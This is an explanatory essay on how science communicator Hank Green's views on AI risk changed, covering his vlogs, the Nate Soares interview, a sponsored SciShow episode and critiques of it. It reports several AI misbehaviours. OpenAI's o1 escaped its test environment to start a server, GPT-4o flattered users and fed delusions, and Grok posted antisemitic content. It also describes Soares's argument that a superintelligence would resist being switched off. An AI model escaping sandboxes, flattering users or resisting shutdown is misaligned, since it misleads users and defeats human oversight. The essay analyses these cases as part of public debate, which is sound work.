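# How Hank Green's views on AI risk and superintelligence have changed

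## Who Hank Green is and what he said about AI before mid-2025

Hank Green is an American science communicator and novelist who has posted videos on YouTube since 2007, when he and his brother, the novelist John Green, started a channel called vlogbrothers. In the second half of 2025 he began to speak at length about the idea that artificial intelligence might one day surpass people and destroy them. He presented a paid episode on the subject for SciShow, a science channel, and interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a critic at fromjason.xyz recalled watching the interview in "utter disbelief". Over the previous fifteen years, Green had mentioned AI occasionally, usually in passing. Those earlier remarks matter mainly as a baseline for judging whether he changed his mind in 2025 or turned to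 a question he had never taken up.

Green trained in the life sciences, not computing. He told The Pew Charitable Trusts in *A Conversation with Hank Green* (2025) that he has an undergraduate degree in biochemistry and a master's in environmental studies. The same interview reports that he had more than 30 million subscribers across his YouTube channels by January 2025. Hard Fork (2024), a New York Times technology podcast, put his TikTok following at 8 million.

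Green speaks for himself on vlogbrothers and on hankschannel, his personal channel. A team works on the scripts for SciShow and for Crash Course, a series of free video lessons that many American schools use. Both come from Complexly, the educational media company he co-founded. Green told The Pew Charitable Trusts that everything on SciShow and Crash Course is fact-checked, while the videos on his own channel, where he works through a problem on camera, are not. A sentence about AI in a SciShow script is therefore better checked than one in a monologue, but it is weaker evidence of what Green believes. The Verge reported that Green and his brother gave up their ownership of Complexly in early 2026 and turned it into a nonprofit.

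*Superintelligence* means an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. *Near-term harms*, such as fraud, bias, job loss and false information, come from AI systems that exist now or will soon. A person can worry about near-term harms and dismiss superintelligence as fantasy, worry about superintelligence and dismiss near-term harms, or worry about both.

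### First mentions, 2010 to 2022

In April 2010 Green posted a four-minute vlogbrothers video called "Google in your Brain". TheTVDB's *Google in your Brain* (2020), a page in a public catalog of television and web series, lists its topics as perfectly accurate speech recognition, "the unlikeliness of artificial intelligence", bionic implants, and how bad Google was at understanding him. The description doesn't explain why he thought artificial intelligence unlikely. In 2010 people often used the term casually to mean a machine with something like a human mind, which is probably what he meant. That was an ordinary view two years before neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition.

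Six years later he presented episode 23 of Crash Course Philosophy, a lesson on whether a machine could have a mind. According to the outline in Crash Course's *Artificial Intelligence & Personhood*, the episode covers "strong AI", the Turing test and John Searle's reply to it. A fuller description, reposted on a personal blog in Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *Artificial Intelligence & Personhood* (2023), adds "weak AI". Weak AI is a program that does a particular job that would take thought if a person did it, such as playing chess, while strong AI would be a machine that really thinks.

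In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The philosopher John Searle responded in 1980 with the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. He receives slips of paper with Chinese writing, looks up the shapes, and passes back copies of the shapes the rules prescribe. Chinese speakers outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer manipulating symbols by rule understands nothing either, however well it does on Turing's test. Green illustrated the puzzle by trying to work out whether his brother John was a robot.

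Green was presenting other people's positions here, so this doesn't show that he held any of them. He was also discussing whether machines can understand, which bears on whether they are people but much less on whether they can do harm. A room that returned perfect instructions for making a weapon would be just as dangerous if the clerk inside didn't understand them.

SciShow Tangents, a Complexly podcast on which Green and his colleagues compete to tell the best science facts, covered AI in February 2019, but its format leaves little room for argued positions. On 20 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, John Green talked on vlogbrothers about how his brother's novels had "managed to foresee everything from ChatGPT to Late Stage Twitter", as TheTVDB's *The Best Books Get Better* (2022) puts it. Novels aren't forecasts, and the compliment came from his brother, but by the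 end of 2022 Green had probably considered that machines might talk.

### "The Coming AI Invasion"

On 31 March 2023, Green made his own argument in "The Coming AI Invasion", a four-minute vlogbrothers video. In the description, reproduced in TheTVDB's *The Coming AI Invasion* (2023), he wrote that he loved looking at things "through the lens of ecology", the subject of much of his education, and that this was only "SOME" of what he was thinking. The fullest written account of the video is Video Highlight's *The Coming AI Invasion*, a machine-made summary. Its outline is clear enough, but one detail is probably wrong, and its wording may not be Green's.

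The argument starts with an example from Hawaii, where sugar planters brought in mongooses in 1883 to kill the rats that were eating their cane. But the mongooses also ate native birds and their eggs, and they are still on the islands.

Green compared AI to a species introduced in this way. Video Highlight calls the invaders "counterfeit humans", which presumably means programs that write or talk well enough to pass for people. The comparison treats a society as an ecosystem. Its members have always been able to assume that anything that talks like a person is one, so they have had little reason to develop defenses against convincing imitations. Green added that some groups might have fewer "immunities" than others to such rapid change.

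His example of an escape was a leaked large language model, a type of AI trained on huge amounts of text to produce language and used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. He pointed out that anyone could now download it and teach it to behave however they wanted. Meta's LLaMA fits this description far better than OpenAI's GPT-2, the model Video Highlight names, because OpenAI published GPT-2 itself, in stages, during 2019. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, four weeks before Green's video, someone posted the files for anyone to download.

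The leak resembles the mongooses mainly in that nobody can take either of them back. A few dozen animals become a breeding population, spread across country where trappers will never find them all. A model is a file of numbers, and once thousands of people have copies, the company can't erase them by withdrawing its own, or shut down a chatbot running on somebody's home computer. The company's safety measures don't last long either, because anyone with the file can train it further on examples they choose until it loses whatever restraint it had.

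Green did not oppose all introductions. Ecologists still practice biological control, the deliberate release of one species to hold down another, but they now look for a species that attacks only one target, and they test it first. According to Video Highlight, Green thought that careful thinking beforehand leads to better introductions, and he credited people who were working hard to understand what AI would do. He saw change as inevitable but thought it comes in bursts, and he expected the next couple of decades to be one of them.

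Green's 2023 video belongs with warnings about near-term harms, because its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. The usual argument for extinction by AI rests on three claims: that someone will build a system much more capable than people, that its makers will fail to give it the goals they meant to, and that a system with other goals would have the motive and the power to push humanity aside. A skeptic can reject that argument by denying any one of these claims, but Green's would hold even if all three were false. Mongooses did damage in Hawaii because the islands had no defenses against them, though they were not smarter than Hawaiians and were not trying to take over the islands. A chatbot could likewise do harm even if it were less intelligent than its users and had no goals of its own, because people would use it for their purposes. Better alignment would help only somewhat,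 since a model that does exactly what its user intends is an ideal tool for a user who intends fraud.

The analogy has weak spots. Most species that people carry to new places die out or do little damage, and the mongooses are well known because they were one of the disasters. Files also don't breed. Every copy of a leaked model exists because somebody wanted it, so laws and websites can limit its spread in ways that nobody can with a wild animal. And people can learn to distrust a fluent stranger much faster than a ground-nesting bird can evolve a fear of a new predator. The comparison is a good reason for caution about releases that nobody can reverse, but a poor guide to how bad any particular release will be.

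Introduced species sometimes drive native ones to extinction, but there is no sign that Green took the analogy that far. Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence, signed by leading researchers and company heads, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Any response from Green left little trace. His apparent silence is weak evidence that he dismissed the concern, because he had announced a diagnosis of Hodgkin lymphoma earlier that May. He spent the summer in chemotherapy and much of the following year explaining cancer to his audience.

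### Interviews of 2024 and 2025

Green discussed AI again in March 2024, this time as a problem for people who make things on the internet. He was guest host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, where he interviewed its usual host, Nilay Patel (Patel, 2024, *Guest host Hank Green makes Nilay Patel explain why websites have a future*). Green asked whether The Verge had an AI policy, and Patel cheerfully admitted that he had let ChatGPT pad out the second half of an article about printers to see how Google would rank it. Green thought the web was in trouble. He reasoned that if it costs 50 cents to fill the entire web with junk, then junk will fill it, and he was glad not to be Google. This is close to his 2023 worry, though the concern is now low cost rather than a leak. Both involve something fluent and abundant entering a system that had relied on writing being costly to produce.

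Two months later the hosts of Hard Fork asked him whether, in five years, AI could do most or all of what he did for a living. Green protested that they had invited him to talk about TikTok, and he never quite answered. He wondered whether it was all right that people had so easily "accepted" a future in which companies train systems on everyone's creations and then let them replace the creators "to some extent". He felt worse about AI-generated images than about AI-generated text but could not say why.

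He was uneasy about AI in 2024, but he also used chatbots regularly and knew fairly precisely where they failed. When he couldn't understand a paragraph in a scientific paper, he pasted it into a chatbot and asked what it meant. He also had a chatbot check his scripts, though he asked the hosts not to air his comments about this without a disclaimer. He said it caught real errors and oversimplifications but also objected to correct statements and missed some errors, so a human fact-checker still reviewed the scripts afterwards.

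In the same conversation, while talking about social media algorithms, Green compared people to monkeys with guns, hurt by a new toy and unable to work out why. Casey Newton, one of the hosts, suggested that humanity was more like Darwin's finches and needed a few generations to grow longer beaks. Green agreed that this was possible, "but not if it keeps changing so fast". This is similar to the point about immunities, that people do develop defenses but may not develop them in time, although Green was not talking about superintelligence here, or even mainly about AI.

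AI does not seem to have preoccupied Green early in 2025. None of the ten vlogbrothers titles that TheTVDB lists from mid-March to mid-April mentions AI, while tariffs, government spending and his own health all appear. Titles are weak evidence, though, and by late May he had plenty to say about AI as a guest on a podcast about online speech. Students' use of chatbots alarmed him because he thought people build themselves by doing hard things, and chatbots make it so easy not to. He said some students were surely using the tools well, and he had no idea whether a student who drafts an essay with AI and then edits it learns less or more than one who works hard on it alone. He wanted schools to have AI tutors designed for children instead of general chatbots.

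His sharpest complaint was about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. He said ChatGPT had never told him that one of his ideas was bad. It approved of a stupid idea when he presented it as his own, he said, but called the same idea terrible when he attributed it to some jerk on Twitter. Trying to recall the name for the work of preventing such problems, he suggested "alignment" and wondered whether it was the AI version of content moderation. His example was keeping a school's chatbot from flirting with students. People who fear superintelligence also use "alignment" for the problem of controlling a system more capable than humans, but nothing he said that day suggests he had this in mind.

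He did touch on two larger matters. He had been trying to make a video on whether computers will ever suffer, which he found difficult and thought important. The topic extends the old Crash Course question about machine minds to whether a machine could be harmed. Near the end he predicted, half joking, that everyone would eventually sign up with one AI god or another and learn to hate the neighbors who had picked a different one, until people killed each other over it. He then asked whether the listeners knew that he also writes science fiction.

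## The 2025 videos on superintelligence and the objections to them

In May 2025 Green's main worry about AI was chatbots that flatter students. Some months later he spent about an hour on hankschannel talking with Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. No sponsor paid for the conversation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of an April 2026 Washington Post article. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended it, though 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* concedes that it also drew plenty of bad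 reviews.

### The interview with Nate Soares

Soares starts with how companies make AIs, which Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) describes as "grown not crafted". To make a language model, engineers start with billions of random numbers, feed the model text, and let an automatic procedure adjust each number toward a value that would have given a better answer. They don't write the model's behavior line by line. After enough rounds, the model can write an essay or a computer program, but nobody can identify the numbers responsible and explain them.

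Training of this kind selects for behavior, and the same behavior can come from many different motives. Soares compares the process with evolution, a comparison he also discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favored creatures that left descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once they were clever enough. A chatbot trained to be helpful may likewise have picked up a mix of drives that looks like helpfulness in the situations it has met so far. Nobody chose those drives or knows what they would lead to in a far more capable system.

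According to the host who introduced him on KERA's *Think with Krys Boyd*, a Texas radio program, Soares thinks there is a strong chance that an AI that had surpassed people would have little use for them. His argument doesn't depend on the AI hating anyone. It would still need energy and materials to pursue its goals, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. People would then be like a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster. The beginner can't predict the moves that will beat him, but he can be pretty sure that he will lose.

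Engineers normally learn from failure, as they did when early aircraft crashed. Soares argues that they couldn't do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it. He therefore wants governments to ban its development. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries could work together to stop it.

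The claim about retries is probably the most disputable. AI companies have released dozens of models and have had a lot of practice finding and correcting bad behavior. Skeptics expect that practice to carry over to stronger systems. The reply is that a system too weak to escape has every reason to behave well, whatever its goals, so its good behavior is poor evidence about how a system strong enough to overpower humans would act. That may be right, but it is awkward for Soares because it means hardly any test on a weak system could count as evidence against his view.

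The argument also depends on several claims all being true. Suppose a listener considers four of them: that training produces drives nobody chose, that those drives would set a superintelligence against people, that people couldn't stop it, and that no earlier failure would have taught them how. If he gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all four is about 41 percent. If he gives each a 50 percent chance, it is about 6 percent. He can therefore find every claim plausible and the conclusion unlikely, although a 6 percent chance of the world ending is still high.

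Green gave the argument a friendly hearing. The critic at fromjason.xyz thought he was "outright gushing" over Soares and had failed to think critically. But the same critic noticed that Green "kept asking questions that Nate didn't seem to like", or couldn't answer. In the critic's telling, Green kept favoring ordinary explanations while Soares tried to steer him toward exotic ones. That observation deserves some weight because it comes from someone trying to show that Green had been credulous, and it makes the hour-long interview hard to describe as a conversion. However, the essay quotes none of the questions, so it doesn't show which of Soares's claims Green doubted.

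### "We've Lost Control of AI"

Green's next big video on the subject was "We've Lost Control of AI", made for SciShow and paid for by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. In it, Green told viewers that a "hunk of computer code" can mimic a person's agency without anyone really knowing how, and compared it to a black box. These lines appear in fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, an early draft of the essay with notes from the episode.

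The black box argument is similar to Soares's point about growing and crafting, but Green supported it with an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Carl Brown, a programmer who makes YouTube videos as Internet of Bugs, had already published a rebuttal of that essay and thought SciShow should not have relied on it. The disagreement is partly about what "know" means. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a model performs and how they trained it, but they mostly can't trace why a trillion of those operations produce one answer and not another.

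Brown's angriest complaint in *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* was that the episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project got the pace of the two technologies wrong. In the notes to a follow-up, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he pointed out that news of nuclear fission came in January 1939, the project started in June 1942, and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima followed in August 1945. Neural networks date back to the 1940s, so AI's development looks slower by this measure.

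But the result depends on where one starts counting. ChatGPT appeared a little over five years after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. The bombing of Hiroshima came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Predictability is a more important difference than speed. The physicists could calculate a good deal of what a bomb would do before they set one off, and nobody can do that for a new AI model. If this is the relevant comparison, likening AI to the Manhattan Project makes AI look better than it should.

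Some of the smaller objections hold up better. Brown criticized the episode for repeating OpenAI's claim to a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, because the organizers had not graded OpenAI's answers. They did grade Google DeepMind's and confirmed a gold-medal score, so SciShow could have used that stronger example. Green also described a test of whether Anthropic's Claude models would help with biological weapons, and Brown pointed out that Anthropic had disabled the safeguards beforehand. Testers do this to learn what a model could do for someone who got around them, which is worth knowing. But the test is a poor illustration of an alignment failure, and a viewer could easily conclude that the public chatbot had gone wrong.

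### The missing word and the Nobel laureates

Green's main appeal to authority was the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning from 2023. He read nearly all of it aloud but left out the word "extinction", which is also missing from the video's description.

This cut is a real fault because it changes the statement people signed. Someone who worries only about fraud and unemployment could endorse the shortened sentence. The critic at fromjason.xyz wondered whether Green was embarrassed, wanted to spare his viewers anxiety, or wanted to alarm them just enough that they would click. ControlAI is an unlikely source of the change, since it promises in its *2025 Impact report* to tell lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words" and uses "extinction" freely on its website. Somebody at SciShow probably softened the line, though the reason is unknown.

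Green introduced the signatories as "Nobel Prize winners, scientists, and even AI company CEOs". The critic, relying on Brown, objected that the laureates had signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But Green was right. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry respectively, both signed the Statement on AI Risk. In the notes to the follow-up, Brown also lists Hinton as a signatory of both documents. Still, two laureates are barely enough to justify the plural, and both won their prizes more than a year after signing. Hassabis is also one of the AI company CEOs, since he runs Google DeepMind.

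The Red Lines call has a more impressive list of signatories. Brown names eleven laureates who signed it but not the Statement, including Jennifer Doudna, Maria Ressa and Joseph Stiglitz, though a few of them shared in prizes that went to their organizations. The call appeared in September 2025, more than two years after the Statement, so the critic is wrong to treat it as the "original document" from which the Statement's backers removed the inconvenient details. The call also gives little support to the view that superintelligence is a fairy tale. Its signatories warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and mention engineered pandemics alongside disinformation and mass unemployment.

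### What ControlAI bought, and what Green lent it

At the end of the SciShow episode, Green sent viewers to ControlAI's website, where they could sign up for its political campaign. The episode had drawn 1.8 million views by April 2026, according to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, told the Post that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that creators were a big part of how the public now gets information.

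There are good reasons not to read the script as Green's testimony, even though a sponsor that pays for this kind of access is buying the host's credibility along with the audience. The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026) reports that Complexly has more than 70 staff, and a SciShow host reads what a team has prepared. SciShow has also covered this subject without Green. Stefan Chin presented *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, which SciShow made with the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extinction.

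It is unclear how much ControlAI shaped Green's script. ControlAI had a large influence on a script for another channel, Rational Animations. *RA x ControlAI video* discloses that Miotti worked on that script with one of the channel's writers and that ControlAI gave several rounds of comments. There is no sign of a similar arrangement at SciShow.

Green and his brother still owned Complexly, so he could presumably have turned the episode down. His taking part is decent evidence that he thought the warning respectable enough for SciShow's audience, but very weak evidence that he expected it to come true.

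His recommendation of the YouTube channel AI in Context is more informative, because he is not reported to have received anything for it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and wants more people to work on AI risk, runs the channel. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (Messinger and Floyd, 2025) announced the channel's second long video on 2 October. Sometime between then and Christmas Eve, Green posted about the video to his own subscribers and told them to watch it twice "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet". According to *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two*, he had not used such a post to promote anyone else's channel in the previous year.

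Green promoted 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, which had 2.7 million views by December, rather than the channel's first release, which had 8.9 million and dramatized a forecast in which AI improves itself until it is out of control. *MechaHitler* recounts how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok spent 16 hours on 8 July 2025 posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, while nobody at Musk's company could explain why. The video presents this as a small case of a company losing control of its AI, and so a warning about larger ones. But a viewer can find the incident alarming without believing anything about extinction, because the harm has already happened. Green's post had no obvious effect on the number of views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

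### Whether the warning helps AI companies

The critic at fromjason.xyz distinguishes between a company that buys a minute in the middle of a video and one that pays for a video about its own cause. In the second case, he writes, the video is the advertisement. The distinction seems fair, since a phone company that sponsors an episode on volcanoes has no stake in the subject. Green told The Verge in 2026 that one can't put brand deals in the middle of educational videos for classrooms. SciShow is not primarily a classroom series, but the reasoning surely applies more strongly when the sponsor's cause is the lesson. The payment doesn't make the claims false, but it is a reason to check each of them.

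Brown went further and said that ControlAI seemed to him to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The suspicion is that talk of godlike machines flatters the companies building them and invites rules that only those companies can afford to follow. But ControlAI's stated aim, in its *Superintelligent AI*, is to prohibit what the leading companies are trying to build. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, published in ControlAI's newsletter, Bilge (2026) attacked OpenAI over a report that it had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI also spend money fighting people like Miotti, whom they call "doomers".

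A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. The critic couldn't work out who funds ControlAI. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to the wider movement against AI catastrophe, were also early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's political groups say the movement's preferred rules would favor Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticized its safety practices, told The Washington Post that campaigners are not trying to help the AI companies, but that many of them may be "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to support proposals that would hurt them. That is a problem for parts of the movement, but not obviously for a group that wants a ban.

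The fromjason.xyz essay accuses ControlAI of lobbying Congress for AI licenses. The critic expects licensing to wipe out open models, which anyone can download and run. Small companies, unlike large ones, often can't pay lawyers to get a license. A company also can't promise a regulator that it will control a model after giving the files away.

ControlAI's call for a ban on superintelligence only partly answers the critic, since somebody would have to decide which projects come too close to superintelligence, and that could easily turn into a system of permits. How much the rules favored large companies would then depend on the threshold. Most open projects would never come near one that covered only the very largest training runs, but the critic would have a point if it were lower. Green had some reason of his own to favor controls on release, since he had worried about a leaked, downloadable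 model in "The Coming AI Invasion" two years before this episode.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

The critic wrote the essay on a trip to Savannah, Georgia, where guides tell tourists ghost stories outside the old mansions but seldom mention the enslaved people who once lived there. He argues that warnings about extinction similarly draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who called them an "adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacks the debate over what regulation should solve. He also recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about AI's existing harms in 2023, Hinton replied that they "weren't as existentially serious". Brown's notes include some of the issues that might be crowded out, such as job losses, police surveillance and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

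The best evidence suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe don't distract ordinary audiences from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs, which remained the larger concern throughout. Similarly, when the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, asked people to rank their concerns, existential risk came last.

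The experiments only briefly exposed people to headlines, though, and they didn't test legislators, who have less attention to spare and can hold only so many hearings. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Washington Post that money pouring into the rival camps has polarized the field and weakened policy just when civil rights need attention. The experiments don't address that complaint, but they do suggest that SciShow's viewers were unlikely to forget about scams because Green had told them about superintelligence.

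Neither Green nor SciShow seems to have answered Brown or the fromjason.xyz essay point by point. The closest thing to a reply is Green's April 2026 statement to The Washington Post, in which he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us and said he wanted his viewers to meet a variety of views. He pointed to his unsponsored interviews, which included critics of AI hype as well as Soares. That is a good defense of his personal channel, hankschannel, but a weaker defense of SciShow, because SciShow viewers who never looked up the other channel would have heard only the case that ControlAI paid for.

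## How Green ranked the dangers of AI in his monologue and interviews

In a long hankschannel video called "This Is Going to Be Very Messy", Green went through the dangers of AI and ranked superintelligence below a more ordinary one. The viewer who recommended it in Rec League's *This is Going to be Very Messy* was pleased that he was "not just complaining about AI". Green probably posted the video between August 2025 and March 2026. He mentioned Elon Musk's talk of using the chatbot Grok to get people to have more babies, which sounds like a remark Musk made in August 2025, and a written summary of the video was online by 31 March 2026.

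That summary, *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, is the fullest account of what he said. Somebody else wrote it, so it is more reliable on which dangers he listed than on how he phrased them.

### A list in order of time

Green started with harms that AI already causes, including slop, the cheap machine-made material that fills social media. Elsewhere, after scrolling through clips made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, he asked for "a single reason" why it should exist, according to The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty*. The clips included Martin Luther King Jr. using Gen Z slang and an old woman arguing with police about feeding her pet bear. The other present harms on his list were biased algorithms, the taking of people's creative work, chatbots that feed delusions, jailbreaking (wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards) and the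 cost of energy.

Green thought AI companies understate how much electricity AI will need and power companies exaggerate it, because forecasts of huge demand help them get local governments to pay for new infrastructure. His own concern about energy was the utility bills of people who were already short of money.

Green's next group was dangers he expected soon. The boom in AI investment might be a bubble. Credentials might come to mean less, and models might get worse as they trained on text that other models had written. He also feared that people would lose any shared sense of what is true. He was sure he had already mistaken AI-generated videos for real ones without finding out. He said political campaigns were already working on how their candidates appear in AI search results. The last danger in this group was the concentration of power in a few companies.

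The long-term dangers Green listed were lost apprenticeships, minds that weaken from disuse, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and superintelligence. Beginners learn by being paid to make bad logos, write simple database queries and do basic legal research. Green worried that if AI does this work, nobody will hire people who are still learning, and in five or ten years there will be few experienced people left.

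No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since it saves a junior's salary now and can hope to hire someone a competitor trained. But the argument depends on AI replacing beginners and not senior staff. If AI does the senior work too, the shortage of experts will matter much less than mass unemployment.

### Sycophancy as an alignment failure

Green's most concrete example of bad alignment came partly from people who wrote to him claiming to have made important scientific discoveries. He thought they were in psychotic states that chatbots had encouraged. In May 2025 he had compared alignment to content moderation, but he now used the word much as safety researchers do. In his example, a company trains a model to be helpful and unintentionally gets one that indulges delusions.

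Companies train chatbots by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and training the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. People like accuracy, but they also like hearing that they are right, so the training partly rewards agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that praised almost anything, and withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user with an odd theory of physics might once have given up when a friend looked doubtful, but a flattering chatbot accepts the theory and helps extend it, and the user can bring the extended theory back the next day.

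Some people predicted this, contrary to the summary of the video. Researchers had measured sycophancy in language models by 2022, and the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. People also had delusions about radio and television, and it is still unclear how often a chatbot causes a breakdown and how often it only supplies the subject matter for one that would have happened anyway.

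Sycophancy shows that training can produce behavior its designers didn't want, which is only part of the case Soares had made to Green. In this instance, the model flattered because OpenAI's training rewarded flattery. Soares also worries about a model that earns its rewards by behaving as intended for years while acquiring drives nobody can see. And OpenAI could roll back its update, but he thinks a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it.

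The example is better evidence about companies. Belshaw's *On 'AI psychosis'* raises the possibility that training can't easily remove sycophancy because users want models that say encouraging things. When OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o, the model most associated with flattery, many of its users were furious. So a company may know how to make a chatbot more honest but lose customers if it does.

### Why he put corporate power first

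Green thought the greatest danger was that a handful of companies now shape how billions of people understand the world. He named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI. They do this through recommendation systems, which choose what people see, and through language models, which write the answers people read. He thought social media had split the public into groups that believed different things, and that AI would do the reverse and narrow what people hear, because so few companies make the models. Musk's remark about babies mattered to him because the owner of a chatbot was openly saying that the chatbot would influence how people live.

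Green had long been concerned about recommendation systems, having depended on YouTube's for a living for years. In *How to Fix the Internet*, he wrote that these systems "are the engines that build our reality" and that platforms must admit they aren't neutral. In *Hank Green*, Sharma reports Green's view that the technology sorts people into silos because it is very good at keeping them watching, which is what the platforms get paid for, rather than because its engineers are incompetent.

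Green's ranking requires little speculation, because the companies, feeds and chatbots already exist and the harm could get worse without any new invention. But a more likely danger can still matter less. If superintelligence has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is eight million, and it is hard to see how slanted chatbot answers could do comparable harm.

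Green could reply that the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, while anyone can observe a feed's influence. A better defense, though there is no sign he made it, is that the two dangers are connected, because a public that gets its facts from AI companies is badly placed to decide whether those companies should build superintelligence.

Some of the evidence on Green's own list counts against his ranking. A chatbot that agrees with everybody doesn't narrow what people believe, since it gives each user a different version of the truth. Owners also have less control over their chatbots than he suggests. xAI later blamed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 on a code update that had made it echo users' extremist posts. If xAI can cause this by accident, it can hardly rely on Grok to persuade people to have larger families. Cruder steering does work, however, and one edit changed what a great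 many people read in May 2025. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, and xAI said that somebody had changed its instructions without authorization.

### Cal Newport's case that big models would stall

In the second half of the video, Green talked with Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist who writes books about work and technology. Newport compared the largest language models to Formula 1 cars, impressive but no use for getting to work. He thought companies were building them mostly to outdo each other, and that the profits would eventually come from small, specialized models that could run on a phone. Anyone could then afford to compete, today's leaders would lose their advantage, and the bubble might deflate sooner than people expected.

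Newport's main evidence was Orion, a model that OpenAI made five to ten times bigger than GPT-4 and released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was better than GPT-4, but nowhere near five times better. Newport said Meta and xAI had similar disappointments, so the industry turned to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. He expected diminishing returns there too. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he told NPR that it was "not a transformative piece of technology" (Georgetown University, *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*).

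Nobody doubted that returns would diminish, though. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to the computing power used in training raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by only about 11 percent. Nobody could tell from this relationship how useful a small cut in error would be in practice, or what other kinds of training would add.

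They added a great deal, and progress in 2026 exceeded Newport's forecast. By the end of that year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These were large general models, the kind he had called impractical. Newport was still skeptical in April 2026, when he and the technology critic Ed Zitron discussed the "hype" around Anthropic's Claude Mythos in Better Offline's *Cal Newport on Mythos and Anthropomorphization* (2026). He may have been right that increasing size alone was bringing smaller and smaller gains, but he was wrong to conclude that rapid progress was ending. His argument about business is harder to judge, because the companies' revenues and spending have both grown enormously.

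Newport also had an argument that didn't depend on a slowdown. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, he disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people already can't control AI. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a file. The server did not turn on because the testers had set up the test system incorrectly. o1 found another opening they had left by mistake, got out of its intended environment, and started the server itself.

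Newport objected that Yudkowsky used the word "AI" too loosely. A language model only takes in text and produces the next word. In the security test, it was part of a larger program that prompted it for instructions and carried them out. The distinction is useful because programmers can restrict what the surrounding program is able to do. But a break-in would still harm the server's owner, even if the model had only produced the instructions. Companies also have a strong reason to loosen the restrictions, because people want agents that finish the job and every restriction makes an agent less useful.

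Newport's forecast didn't fit well with Green's ranking either. If small models had prevailed and the leading companies had lost their advantage, control over what people read would have spread to many more firms. Green's greatest fear would have shrunk along with the fear of superintelligence. The success of the large models in 2026 makes both fears more plausible. It also leaves him with a difficult choice about models that anyone can download, because they are the obvious remedy for concentrated power but he warned about them in 2023.

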